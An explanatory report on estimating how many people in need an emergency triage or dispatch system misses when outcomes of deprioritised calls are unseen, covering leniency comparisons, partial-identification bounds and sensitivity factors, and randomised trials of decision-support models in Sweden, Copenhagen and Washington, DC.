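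This problem is more serious when the analyst wants to measure harm from waiting than when they want to measure need. A clinician's readiness to test does not change whether a patient arrived with a blocked artery. But patients whose clinicians test more readily may also get better nursing or closer monitoring, which can affect whether they are alive a year later.

### Are strict staff just lenient staff with a higher bar?

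The 5% yield in the example assumes that A would have tested everyone whom B tested, plus 100 more. Economists call this monotonicity. Real clinicians may disagree about which patients look worrying. Suppose both had seen the same 1,000 patients and chosen as follows:

| | Patients | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Tested by both | 120 | 25 |
| Tested only by A | 180 | 20 |
| Tested only by B | 80 | 15 |

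A still tests 300 patients and finds 45 cases, and B still tests 200 and finds 40. But B has now missed at least 20 cases, and A has missed 15 that B would have caught. The 5% comes from the difference between two groups with disease rates of 11% and 19%, and is not the rate in any group of patients. If B were a little more skilled, B might find more cases than A with fewer tests, and the extra tests would have a negative yield. That would expose the problem, which is hard to see when the figure is as plausible as 5%.

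There is good evidence that staff differ in skill as well as strictness. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendation, while the other 10% did not. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, a study of diagnostic imaging, estimates greater losses from testing the wrong patients than from testing too many. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that low-testing staff tested fewer high-risk patients as well as fewer low-risk ones.

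The main reply is that the errors may largely cancel out. Henrik Sigstad used panels of judges who voted on the same case, so disagreements could not come from differences between cases. *Are strict judges always strict?* (BI Norwegian Business School, 2026) reports the results for more than 2,900 cases in five legal settings, including the US Supreme Court and a Norwegian appeal court. In up to half of the cases where judges disagreed, a generally lenient judge took the tougher side against a generally strict one. But the judges who voted for the tougher outcome were still stricter on average than those who voted against it, and this weaker condition was enough to keep the bias in the usual estimates small.

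This is reassuring for studies that average over many decision-makers, such as the one on triage shifts, but less so for a comparison of two clinicians. A triage nurse with a queue may also be less consistent than appeal judges, who have time and a written file.

Contraction is less vulnerable to this objection. It compares outcomes observed in two similar groups of defendants, so the strict judge need not have jailed everyone the lenient judge jailed. Differences in skill still matter, because an unusually perceptive lenient judge will make the combination of judge and model look good. A model that replaced an average judge might then do worse than the test suggested.

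### What several decision-makers can establish exactly

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call contraction a heuristic and work out what such data can establish in general. They start with chance assignment and decision-makers who differ in how often they follow cases up. These conditions alone do not fix the share of all cases with need. With one further condition, the share among cases with the same recorded features is

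share with need = Cov(D × Y, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

where Z identifies the decision-maker, D is 1 if the case had follow-up, Y is the recorded outcome, and Cov means covariance. For two clinicians, this is the difference in the share of patients found to have the disease divided by the difference in the share tested. In the example, it is (4.5% − 4.0%) / (30% − 20%), or 5%.

The calculation is the same as before, but the 5% now describes all 1,000 patients instead of only the extra 100. This is right only if the extra 100 are typical of everyone. Chen and colleagues say this condition holds in any of three situations: the recorded features include everything that predicts need; the unrecorded factors behind the decision are unrelated to those behind the outcome; or a more lenient decision-maker raises every case's chance of follow-up by the same number of percentage points, whatever the unrecorded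 factors.

None of these fits ordinary clinical judgement very well. A clinician with time for 100 more tests will probably give them to the more worrying of the remaining patients. Chen and colleagues consider the condition often implausible, and without it they give only a range for the share of patients with the disease. The lower limit is the largest share that any decision-maker found, here A's 4.5%. Assuming that every untested patient had the disease gives 74.5% for A and 84% for B, and the smaller figure is the upper limit.

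The range of 4.5% to 74.5% is wide because even A tested fewer than a third of the patients. A range like this can still help to train a model. Chen and colleagues took 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, invented ten loan officers and hid the outcomes of applicants those officers would have refused. Models trained to do well across the whole range were more accurate than models trained on the single estimates, even when the extra condition held. They suggest that the single estimates did worse because each requires dividing one uncertain quantity by another, which makes it unstable.

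### Would this work for ambulance dispatch?

Calls often go to the next free call-taker, so assignment is plausibly random among calls to one centre in the same hour. Differences between call-takers are harder to find, because two who follow a scripted protocol properly will give the same caller the same priority. Criteria-based systems leave more room for judgement, as do the Swedish centres where nurses can overrule the software.

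In bail cases, a defendant's criminal record exists before the judge sees it, but a call-taker creates much of the record of a call by asking questions and typing the answers. If strict call-takers also record fewer symptoms, calls with the same recorded symptoms will involve different kinds of patient depending on who took the call. An analyst could instead adjust only for what the call-taker cannot influence, such as the time of the call and the caller's previous hospital visits. Call-takers can also affect outcomes directly, for example by coaching a bystander through chest compressions.

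Kiani and colleagues instead learn from quickly reversed decisions. Child welfare agencies record less about children who stay at home than about those they remove, so the researchers use cases in which children returned home within 30 days of removal. They assume that such a quick return usually means the removal was a mistake. The nearest equivalent in dispatch is a call that one person ranks high and a colleague downgrades a few minutes later. But a patient's condition can change in those minutes, so a new priority does not show that the first one was wrong.

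Comparing call-takers who differ only slightly also requires very large samples. Suppose two groups of call-takers each handle 10,000 calls like those in the 10,000-call example. The stricter group ranks 2,000 calls high, including 800 from people in need, and the other ranks 2,400 high, including 830. With 400 more high rankings, the second group finds 30 more people in need, a yield of 7.5%. But this difference of 30 has a standard error of about 39, so chance could easily explain it. Each group would need roughly 65,000 calls for the difference to be twice its standard error. If the groups differed by 100 high rankings instead of 400, with the same yield, each would need about a million calls.

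Even a precise result would reveal only some of the misses. The stricter group missed 200 people in need, and the comparison accounts for 30 of them. The more generous group would also have ranked the calls about the other 170 low. If no call-taker ever sends anyone to a certain kind of call, collecting more calls won't reveal the misses among them.

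## How wide a range of error rates fits the data?

Even when nobody can recover the missing outcomes, an analyst can report every error rate that fits the data and a set of stated assumptions, rather than a single guess about the unseen cases. Econometricians call this partial identification. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) reviews the approach, whose formal study began with Manski's work in 1989. The range of 2.5% to 79% worked out earlier for admissions among English callers who got telephone advice is an example.

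### With no assumptions

In the 10,000-call example, the service followed up 1,800 high-ranked callers, of whom 720 had need, and 800 low-ranked callers, of whom 20 had need. The other 200 high-ranked and 7,200 low-ranked calls have no recorded outcome, so any of those callers might have had need.

| Unseen callers with need | Need, ranked high | Need, ranked low | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
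| None ranked high, all ranked low | 720 | 7,220 | 9.1% |
| All ranked high, none ranked low | 920 | 20 | 97.9% |

The uncorrected sensitivity, 97.3%, is almost the highest figure that the data allow. The low-priority need rate could be anything from 0.25% (20 of 8,000) to 90.25% (7,220 of 8,000). In general, for any group of cases,

share found to have need ≤ true share ≤ share found to have need + share unseen

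so the width of the range equals the share of outcomes that are missing, which is 90% for the low-ranked calls. Ten times as many calls with the same pattern of follow-up would give the same range. Manski separates this kind of uncertainty from statistical imprecision, which does shrink as the data grow.

### Limiting how different the unseen calls can be

The corrections for verification bias assume that low-ranked callers who were not followed up are in need as often as those who were, while the range above makes no assumption about how the two groups compare. An analyst can take a middle position by assuming that their rates of need differ by no more than some factor.

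The usual way to express this uses odds, the chance of need divided by the chance of no need. If p is the need rate among followed-up low-ranked calls and Γ (gamma) is the largest factor by which the odds may differ in either direction, the need rate among the unseen calls lies between

p / [p + Γ × (1 − p)] and Γ × p / [1 − p + Γ × p]

Here p is 2.5%. With a factor of 3, the lower limit is 0.025/2.95, or 0.8%, and the upper limit is 0.075/1.05, or 7.1%. This gives between 61 and 514 misses among the 7,200 unseen calls, or 81 to 534 after adding the 20 known ones. If the unseen high-ranked callers had need at the observed rate of 40%, the system gave a high rank to 800 callers with need, and its sensitivity is between 800/1,334 and 800/881, or 60% and 91%.

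| Factor | Need rate among unseen low-ranked calls | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 1.7–3.7% | 74–85% |
| 2 | 1.3–4.9% | 68–88% |
| 3 | 0.8–7.1% | 60–91% |
| 5 | 0.5–11.4% | 49–93% |
| 10 | 0.3–20.4% | 35–95% |

Holding the unseen high-ranked calls at 40% makes little difference, because there are only 200 of them. If their odds also vary by a factor of 3, the range is 59% to 91%.

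Chance matters more, since 20 cases in 800 would be unsurprising if the underlying rate were anywhere from about 1.6% to 3.8%. Applying the factor of 3 to both rates widens the range for sensitivity from 60%–91% to 50%–93%. More follow-up of the same kind would remove only this extra width.

### The confounding function

Rambachan and colleagues put many such assumptions into one form. They define the confounding function δ(x) as the need rate among unseen cases with features x, minus the need rate among followed-up cases with the same features. Then, for cases with those features,

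overall need rate = need rate among followed-up cases + share unseen × δ(x)

Setting δ to zero means assuming that no unrecorded factors matter. Without any assumptions, δ for the low-ranked calls could be anywhere from −2.5 to +97.5 percentage points. The factor of 3 corresponds to a δ between −1.7 and +4.6 points.

Rambachan and colleagues mostly limit the ratio of the two rates, not of the odds. The choice makes little difference for a rare outcome, since tripling a rate of 2.5% gives 7.5% and tripling its odds gives 7.1%. It matters for a common outcome, because tripling a rate of 40% gives an impossible 120%. Both limits apply to outcomes. Several older methods instead limit how strongly hidden factors could have influenced the past decision. Rambachan and colleagues find this hard to assess when a judge or doctor made the decision, or when several people made it in turn.

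A proxy outcome also limits δ, if the proxy matches the truth as often among unseen cases as among followed-up ones. Suppose hospital admission matches need for 97% of followed-up low-ranked callers, and hospitals admitted 2% of the unseen ones. Admission then fails to match need for 3% of the unseen callers. The highest possible δ is 5%, if all the admitted callers had need and so did another 3% who stayed at home. The lowest is 1%, if none of the admitted callers had need, which accounts for two of the three points of mismatch, and the remaining point is callers with need who stayed at home. Sensitivity would then be between 68% and 90%. The assumption is doubtful if the service learned of most outcomes because callers turned up at hospital, since admission would then match need unusually well among followed-up callers.

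Differences between decision-makers imply limits too. For the two invented clinicians in the leniency example, whose results put the overall disease rate between 4.5% and 74.5%, δ is between −17 and +77 points, because 17% of the patients they tested had the disease. These limits rule out very little, but more decision-makers can narrow them. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records, taken separately, limit patients' chance of survival to 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If their patients are alike, the chance must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The lower limit comes from the third clinician, who has the widest range, while the first clinician's range, the narrowest, doesn't affect the result.

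### How much hidden difference would overturn a conclusion?

An analyst who can't settle on a factor can instead start from a conclusion and find its breakdown value, which is the smallest hidden difference at which the conclusion might be false.

Suppose a manager wants to know whether the system ranks at least half of the callers with need as high priority. It does not if it misses more than 800 of them, which would mean that 780 of the 7,200 unseen callers, or 10.8%, had need. The odds at 10.8% are 4.7 times the odds at 2.5%, so the breakdown value is 4.7. For a target of 70% sensitivity it is 1.8. Whether either figure is reassuring depends on why calls go unseen. If callers who got worse usually rang back, the unseen ones are probably better off than the rest, and even 1.8 is reassuring. If many of them died at home or could not be identified, 1.8 is not very reassuring.

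Estimates from real data can be just as sensitive to hidden differences between cases. Rambachan and colleagues analysed 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which knew the outcomes for only the roughly one third that became loans. The bank's data do not show which applicants turned down a loan because a competitor offered better terms, so applicants without loans may differ from borrowers in ways the data miss. If such differences did not affect default, a standard risk score had an AUROC of 0.637. If applicants without loans could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default as similar borrowers, the AUROC could be anything from 0.575 to 0.705. Rambachan and colleagues also built a score that allowed for a factor of 2. Switching to it would change the decision on 10.1% of applications if the bank lent only to the third of applicants with the lowest scores.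 They also use breakdown values to test a gap between income groups.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) calculates breakdown values for comparisons between models, using 390,644 applications to the US lender LendingClub. Only 53,367 of these became loans with known repayment outcomes. Among those loans, a model built from many small decision trees had smaller errors on its worst predictions than logistic regression did. Across all applicants, that ordering held up to a factor of about 2.24 for the worst 5% of predictions and 1.40 for the worst 10%. These values are uncertain because the factor multiplies the followed-up rate, which is an extrapolation for nearly half the applications. In those 180,903 applications, the credit score was below the lender's minimum, and none led to a loan.

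### Outside facts that narrow the range

Knowing the overall share of cases with need would narrow the range more than any other extra fact. If the service knew that exactly 1,000 of its 10,000 callers had need, 260 of those 1,000 would have to be among the unseen calls. Up to 200 of the 260 could be high-ranked, so sensitivity would be between 72% and 92%, without any assumption about hidden differences. If the service knew only that the total was between 900 and 1,100, the range would be 65% to 98%.

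*Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) applies this idea to breast cancer. It uses data on 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health research database. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and 3% of those tested were diagnosed with cancer. Balachandar and colleagues used national statistics to set the cancer rate for all the women at 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among the untested.

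Their model gives each woman a risk score made up of recorded features and an unrecorded part. The chance of a test rises with the score but can also depend directly on some features, such as age. They also assume that doctors are competent, meaning that certain features affect testing only through risk. Height, for example, may be related to cancer, but doctors would not test a taller woman more readily than a shorter one at the same risk.

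Without the known rate, the model learned that cancer risk rises and then falls with age, contrary to medical evidence. The UK invites women for screening from the age of 50, so younger women who have a mammogram are an unusually high-risk group, and their results skewed the model. With the known rate, the model learned a more plausible trend.

Balachandar and colleagues could also check some of the predictions for untested women, because some of these women returned for a later visit. Among those who returned, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had been diagnosed with cancer by then, compared with 1.6% of the lowest fifth. This is better evidence than most such studies can offer, though women who return may differ from those who don't. The method produces a single estimate with a margin of error, and some of the estimate's precision comes from assumptions about the form of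 the model, such as how the unrecorded factor is distributed.

A dispatch service would struggle to find an outside estimate of the share of callers who needed an ambulance quickly. No register records these callers the way cancer registries record cancers. The shares published for Perth and Geneva are based on different definitions as well as different callers.

De-Arteaga and colleagues fill in missing outcomes using expert agreement, which is easier to obtain. Suppose 5,000 of the 7,200 unseen calls are of kinds that every dispatcher ranks low, and the analyst accepts that none had need. The lower limit for sensitivity rises from 9% with no assumptions to 24%. With a factor of 3 for the other 2,200 unseen calls, the range becomes 82% to 95%. But if the 5,000 calls had need at the same 2.5% rate as the rest, the true sensitivity is still 80%, which is below the range. Stronger assumptions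 make a conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

The experiments by De-Arteaga and colleagues don't establish that staff are right when they agree. They used records of 47,305 children referred to the Allegheny County hotline. On the real data, adding the staff's judgements made almost no difference to accuracy, because staff were nearly certain to dismiss only a few of the cases. In a second version, the researchers altered the data so that every child whom staff were likely to dismiss was safe. Adding the judgements then helped a great deal, but the alteration guaranteed that result. The researchers acknowledge that staff might agree because they share a misconception or a bias.

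Their comparison is more useful as a warning sign. They trained one model to predict what staff would do and another to predict the outcome, then looked at the cases that staff confidently dismissed. If the outcome model rates those cases as risky, either the staff or the model must be wrong, and someone should review the cases.

Knowing why outcomes are missing can also narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this for HIV in Malawi, using data that include the reason each person's HIV status is missing. A dispatch service could do the same if it recorded why each caller's identity number was missing.

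### Are wide ranges any use?

In 1954, the statistician William Cochran helped propose worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers. By 1977, as Manski recounts, Cochran thought the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range accurately reports what the data can establish, and that researchers who narrow it with assumptions they can't defend only hide the uncertainty. This is a good argument for reporting the range honestly, but managers still have to make decisions when the range is wide.

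Some decisions don't require a narrow range. Suppose a nurse could phone back every low-ranked caller and would always recognise need. With a factor of 3, between 1.0% and 6.7% of those callers have need. If the service thinks finding one such caller is worth 100 callbacks, phoning everyone is worthwhile at any rate in the range, but if it thinks one is worth only 14, phoning everyone is never worthwhile.

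For values in between, Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose worst possible shortfall from the best action is smallest. If finding a caller with need is worth 30 callbacks, then for every 100 callers, phoning them all wastes 70 callbacks if the need rate is 1.0%, while not phoning them loses a net benefit worth 100 callbacks if the rate is 6.7%, so the rule favours phoning. In a two-way choice like this one, the rule amounts to acting as if the need rate were at the midpoint of the range, here 3.8%.

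Cochran's complaint is still partly right, because the midpoint depends on the extremes. If the range is calculated without assumptions, the midpoint is 45%, and minimax regret would favour phoning everyone even if finding a caller with need were worth only three callbacks. Nobody believes that nearly half of low-ranked callers have need. Minimax regret is sensible only after the analyst has excluded absurd values.

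Comparisons between two systems can survive even the widest range, since the same missing outcomes affect both. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* frames evaluation this way, asking whether a model's recommendations would improve on current human decisions. Suppose a revised system moves 100 low-ranked calls up and 100 high-ranked calls down:

| | Outcome known | Known need | Unseen | Possible need |
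|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved up | 30 | 15 | 70 | 15–85 |
| Moved down | 95 | 4 | 5 | 4–9 |

Whatever happened to the unseen callers, the revised system gives a high rank to at least six more callers with need than the original does, so its sensitivity is higher. With no assumptions, though, the sensitivity of either system could be almost anything. The two ranges overlap, and an analyst who compared them would wrongly conclude that the data can't show which system is more sensitive. The finding that the revised system is more sensitive applies to these 10,000 calls, and it would be circular if the developers had used the 15 known misses to design the revision.

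*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* proves a more general result about yes-or-no algorithms. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by how similar the selection rates are in two groups. For some algorithms, the observed data are enough to show that a better one exists. The paper then constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

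A range can also show whether an estimate is too high or too low. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) calculates the range of sensitivities a diagnostic test could have when the reference test misses cases. For every assumed miss rate above zero, the upper limit was at or below the test's apparent sensitivity. A reader can conclude that the apparent figure is too high without knowing by how much.

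### Where the limit comes from

A factor of 3 is as arbitrary a choice as a factor of 1, but Manski considers a factor of 1 rarely credible for data that nobody collected by design. Mansouri tested what happens when a factor of 1 is wrong, using the 53,367 LendingClub loans with known outcomes. In each of 20 repetitions, Mansouri hid about 55% of the outcomes so that the odds of default were three times as high among the hidden loans. Mansouri then compared three models on their worst 5% and worst 10% of predictions, which gave 120 comparisons.

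| Assumed factor | Comparisons settled | Settled wrongly | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 37 | 0 | 83 |

Assuming no hidden difference gave the right order 104 times, so someone who can tolerate an occasional error might prefer that assumption, but someone approving a triage system probably can't tolerate one. Estimated ranges based on factors below 2 never contained the true value. Even with the correct factor, the ranges contained it in only 11 to 14 of the 20 repetitions for each model, until Mansouri widened them to allow for sampling error.

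One way Mansouri describes to justify a particular factor is to ask clinicians for a plausible range for the unseen need rate, which is easier to think about than odds, and convert that range into a factor. If clinicians believe that between 1% and 6% of unseen low-ranked callers had need, the smallest factor that covers both ends is about 2.5.

The other way is to trace a random sample of the unseen cases. If the service traced 400 of its 7,200 unseen low-ranked callers and found need in 14 of them, the rate for the whole group would be between about 2.1% and 5.8%. Compared with the 2.5% among followed-up calls, the upper end implies a factor of 2.4, or 3.7 after allowing for chance in the 2.5% as well. For those 10,000 calls the service could use the sample's estimate directly. The factor becomes useful in later months without a new sample, provided the reasons for follow-up haven't changed.

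*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) bounds the effects of selection bias, starting from the recorded factors that influence selection. On synthetic data, how well those factors predicted selection gave some indication of how far to trust the bound, but the researchers want more evidence before anyone relies on it.

The traced sample has to be random, because callers traced for sounding worrying provide evidence only about callers like themselves. Mansouri also warns that a limit on the average difference between unseen and followed-up callers need not hold within subgroups. Unseen callers with back pain might have need less often than followed-up ones, and unseen callers with chest pain much more often, even if the difference across both groups combined is only a factor of 2.4. An analyst who wants a range for chest pain alone needs a random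 sample of chest pain calls.

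## What have randomised trials of triage shown?

Followed-up and unseen callers differ in hidden ways because people, or the callers' own circumstances, determine who gets which response. A randomised trial assigns responses by chance, so on average the groups differ only in the response they were assigned. Randomisation does not supply missing outcomes, though. A service that sends an ambulance to a random half of its low-ranked callers still has to find out what happened to the other half.

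### Two patients and one ambulance

Spangler and colleagues found a setting where this problem mostly disappears. Their MADLAD trial ran in the Uppsala and Västmanland dispatch centres from February 2021 to December 2024. It covered priority 2 patients, who were due an ambulance without lights and sirens. When a vehicle came free and at least two of these patients were waiting, the dispatcher could select them on the screen and press a button to compare them. A server then assigned the comparison at random to one of two arms. In one arm, the screen marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model was confident and in orange if it was not. In the other, the server stored the scores without showing them. In both arms, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and then chose a patient.

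Dispatchers excluded comparisons where a factor other than medical risk would decide priority, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold or an ambulance being much closer to one address. They also excluded calls received more than 30 minutes apart.

The model used 2,367 inputs, including 1,432 words and word pairs from the nurses' notes. It predicted four outcomes for each patient and combined the predictions into one score.

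| Predicted outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| The crew's first check of airway, breathing, circulation or consciousness is abnormal | 4 |
| The crew drives to hospital with lights and sirens | 2 |
| The crew gives treatment, such as drugs or oxygen, or alerts the hospital in advance | 1 |
| The patient is admitted within 72 hours or dies within 30 days | 1 |

Hospital outcomes and deaths, which had made up the whole of the researchers' earlier score, now carry only an eighth of the weight.

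### Vital signs as the endpoint

The trial mainly measured whether the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, an early warning score based on vital signs. The researchers calculated the score from the first vital signs the crew recorded. Every patient in a comparison was due an ambulance, so crews normally examined those who had to wait as well as the one who got the first ambulance. If a crew recorded no vital signs, the researchers used the first ones from an emergency department visit within 24 hours. After this substitution, each measurement was missing for at most 5% of patients.

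Spangler and colleagues chose NEWS as the endpoint because the model had not trained on it, but NEWS overlaps with the outcomes the model did train on. The most heavily weighted of these is the crew's first check of the patient, which covers much of what NEWS covers at about the same time. The researchers also set the 4:2:1:1 weights so that the combined score would behave like NEWS in earlier data. The trial is therefore a fair test of whether the model helps dispatchers find patients with abnormal vital signs, but it provides weaker evidence about patients with a stroke or a broken hip, whose vital signs may be normal.

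Crews also examined the waiting patients later, so if one got worse in the meantime, a choice that was right when the dispatcher made it would count as wrong. This could happen in either arm, so it probably adds more noise than bias to the comparison.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons analysed | 585 | 660 |
| First ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS | 62.5% | 68.3% |
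| First ambulance went to the patient with the highest model score | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Average NEWS gap between the patient sent first and the others | 0.62 | 1.08 |

Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time, because ties counted as correct. Dispatchers working alone beat chance by about seven percentage points, and dispatchers who saw the score beat it by nearly 13. Showing the score led to one more correct choice in about every 17 comparisons (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). If dispatchers had always followed the model, they would have been right 72.2% of the time.

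A gap of one NEWS point counts the same as a gap of ten under the main endpoint. The average gap, which does reflect size, was wider when dispatchers saw the score, but not significantly (p = 0.086). Dispatchers seem to have ignored the colour of the marking. They followed red markings 81.7% of the time and orange ones 80.3%, although the model's choice had the highest NEWS in 78.5% of red comparisons and only 67.4% of orange ones.

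The marking may also have saved time. The median time from the comparison to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the score and 202 seconds without it. Spangler and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

### How firm is the Swedish result?

The p-value for the main result was 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers filled in missing vital signs by multiple imputation, in which software generates several plausible values for each gap and the analysis averages over them. These values depend on a random starting number, or seed, and Spangler and colleagues report that changing the seed alone can move the p-value to either side of the limit. They ask readers not to treat the result as a simple yes or no, which seems right. The estimated effect of about six points is close to the five they had expected from pilot data,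 but the data are also compatible with almost no effect.

Spangler and colleagues stopped at 1,245 comparisons, short of the 1,500 in their registered plan, because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis. Stopping for that reason is less worrying than stopping as soon as a result looks good, but even 1,500 was probably too few. The trial was meant to detect a rise from 65.3% to 70.3%, which takes about 1,370 comparisons in each arm by the standard formula for comparing two percentages. With 1,500 in total, it would have detected a rise of that size only about 55% of the time.

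Some dispatchers also seem to have tried to get round the randomisation. To prevent this, the server kept the same patients in the same arm if a dispatcher pressed the button again, but adding another patient could still trigger a new draw. The researchers dropped 350 of the 1,845 comparisons because no ambulance had left before the next comparison involving the same patients, and 200 of those had started in the arm without scores. Patients in the two arms were similar, so a large bias is unlikely. If dispatchers tried again mainly when a choice was hard, the arm without scores lost some of its hardest comparisons, and the trial would understate the model's benefit.

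A further 250 comparisons dropped out because each needed all its patients and at least one had declined to take part. An ethics board had allowed the researchers to include patients without asking first, and the researchers wrote to everyone afterwards.

The trial's data monitoring committee identified no safety problems, but the trial did not test whether patients recovered better when dispatchers saw the score. A higher NEWS suggests that a patient is sicker, not that an ambulance arriving half an hour earlier would help. The trial also did not include callers whom nurses had advised to find care without an ambulance, so it can show that the model improves the order within the queue but not how many people in need never joined it.

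### Alerts for cardiac arrest

In Copenhagen, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) randomised alerts about individual calls rather than comparisons between patients. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* tested a model that analysed emergency calls and estimated every second whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed a threshold, the software randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it.

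Between September 2018 and December 2019, the model processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847. The researchers randomised 5,242 of these and then excluded 4,588, mostly because the patient had not had a cardiac arrest. Among the remaining 654 calls, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups.

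The randomised comparison excluded calls the model did not flag, so it contains none of the model's misses. Blomberg and colleagues could count those misses only because they could match the calls to Denmark's register of cardiac arrests. They found 1,110 confirmed arrests among the processed calls. The model had flagged 85.0% of them and missed about 167, while dispatchers had recognised 77.5% and missed about 250. Only 54 of the dispatchers' misses were among the 654 calls in the comparison.

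Randomising only flagged calls also left little room for the alert to improve recognition. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point improvement, based on an earlier comparison of the model with dispatchers. But dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of flagged arrests without an alert, so even a perfect alert could have added only 9.5 points. Arrests that are easy for a model to detect are probably often easy for people to recognise too.

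Blomberg and colleagues attributed the lack of effect to dispatchers not acting on the alerts. Their reluctance is understandable, since more than four in five alerts were false. Acting on every alert in both groups would have led to 1,519 (2.7%) more lights-and-sirens dispatches. Other callers might then have waited longer, but the trial's main outcome would not have measured this because it covers only recognised arrests.

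If the software had randomly switched the model on or off for each call, both arms would have included the unflagged arrests. The researchers could have compared the share of all arrests that dispatchers recognised in each arm. The effect would have been smaller, because unflagged calls get no alert, but it would have covered all cardiac arrests.

### A nurse instead of an ambulance

A trial in Washington, DC included callers who might get no ambulance. The Lab @ DC, a research team in the city's government, ran the evaluation. Wilson, Johnson, Hatzimasoura and three colleagues published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *A Randomized Controlled Trial Evaluating the Effects of Nurse-led Triage* (2024).

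Call-takers first asked their usual scripted questions and arrived at a code. If the code was one of 50 that a medical team had picked as the least urgent, the caller was an adult calling about their own health, and a nurse was free, the software randomly decided, with even odds, whether to enable a button that connected the caller to a nurse. The nurse could still send an ambulance, book a taxi to a clinic or advise the caller to manage at home. Kevin Wilson, one of the researchers, explains in Probable Causation's *Episode 83* (2022) that call-takers did not have to use the button, and sent a crew in about 40% of the calls where it was available. Callers could also insist on an ambulance.

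The city randomised 6,053 calls between April 2018 and March 2019, with 3,030 in the nurse group (The Lab @ DC, *911 Nurse Triage Line substantially reduces unnecessary ambulance dispatches*, 2022).

| | Usual response | Nurse available |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance sent | 97% | 56% |
| Ambulance took the caller to hospital | 73% | 45% |
| Non-urgent emergency department visit within 24 hours (Medicaid only) | 30% | 25% |
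| Primary care visit within 24 hours (Medicaid only) | 2.5% | 8.2% |

The differences in emergency department and primary care visits had gone after six months.

Before the trial, the researchers showed city officials the outcomes they could measure and asked which would count as success. The officials chose the four in the table and said that a change in the right direction in any of them would be enough. Choosing the outcomes in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever result looks best afterwards. But none of the four would reveal undertriage. If a nurse had told someone with a heart attack to stay at home, the trial would have recorded one fewer ambulance, which the officials had defined as an improvement.

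Wilson says that the researchers detected no obvious harm to callers' health. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event never occurs in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The nurse group had 3,030 calls, so even if perfect follow-up had found no serious harm, the true rate could still have been as high as about 0.1%.

The researchers could trace later care only for callers on Medicaid, about half the total. They could find a caller's Medicaid records using details recorded by an ambulance crew, but for callers whom no ambulance transported they relied mainly on names and phone numbers. Because the nurse line cut ambulance transport, it also made callers harder to trace. The researchers therefore could not follow the two groups equally well, even though randomisation had made them alike at the time of the call.

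Crews went to 97% of callers in the usual-response group, a random half of the eligible low-urgency callers. The crews' findings could still be used to estimate the rate of need among low-priority callers in the 50 codes, with hardly any missing outcomes, but none of the four outcomes measures this rate.

### How many callers would reveal a rare harm?

The Danish audit of deaths on the day of the call judged 0.02% of deprioritised callers to have died a potentially preventable death. Suppose that a new prioritisation system might double that rate. For a trial with two equal arms, the number of callers needed in each is

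n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the harm rates in the two arms. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.0002 and p₂ = 0.0004, n is about 118,000. At that size, the researchers would expect about 24 preventable deaths in one arm and 47 in the other.

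| Harm rate, old system | Harm rate, new system | Callers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.03% | 392,000 |
| 0.02% | 0.04% | 118,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

The 0.1% in the last row is the share of patients in the Finnish study *EMS non-conveyance* who died within 24 hours of a crew leaving them at the scene. Those deaths were not necessarily preventable. A trial that counts all deaths can be smaller, but many deaths would have happened under any system, so the total is much less likely to double than the number of preventable deaths.

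The two Swedish centres handled 51,782 eligible priority 2 patients over the nearly four years of MADLAD. At that pace, enrolling 236,000 patients would take them more than 17 years. The three Danish regions in the audit had 94,488 deprioritised callers in 18 months and could enrol that many in just under four years if every caller took part.

Deaths are more common in hospitals, so trials there can more easily use them as an endpoint. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to test an early warning system based on nurses' records. In the units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others. Both rates are more than 25 times the Danish rate of preventable deaths.

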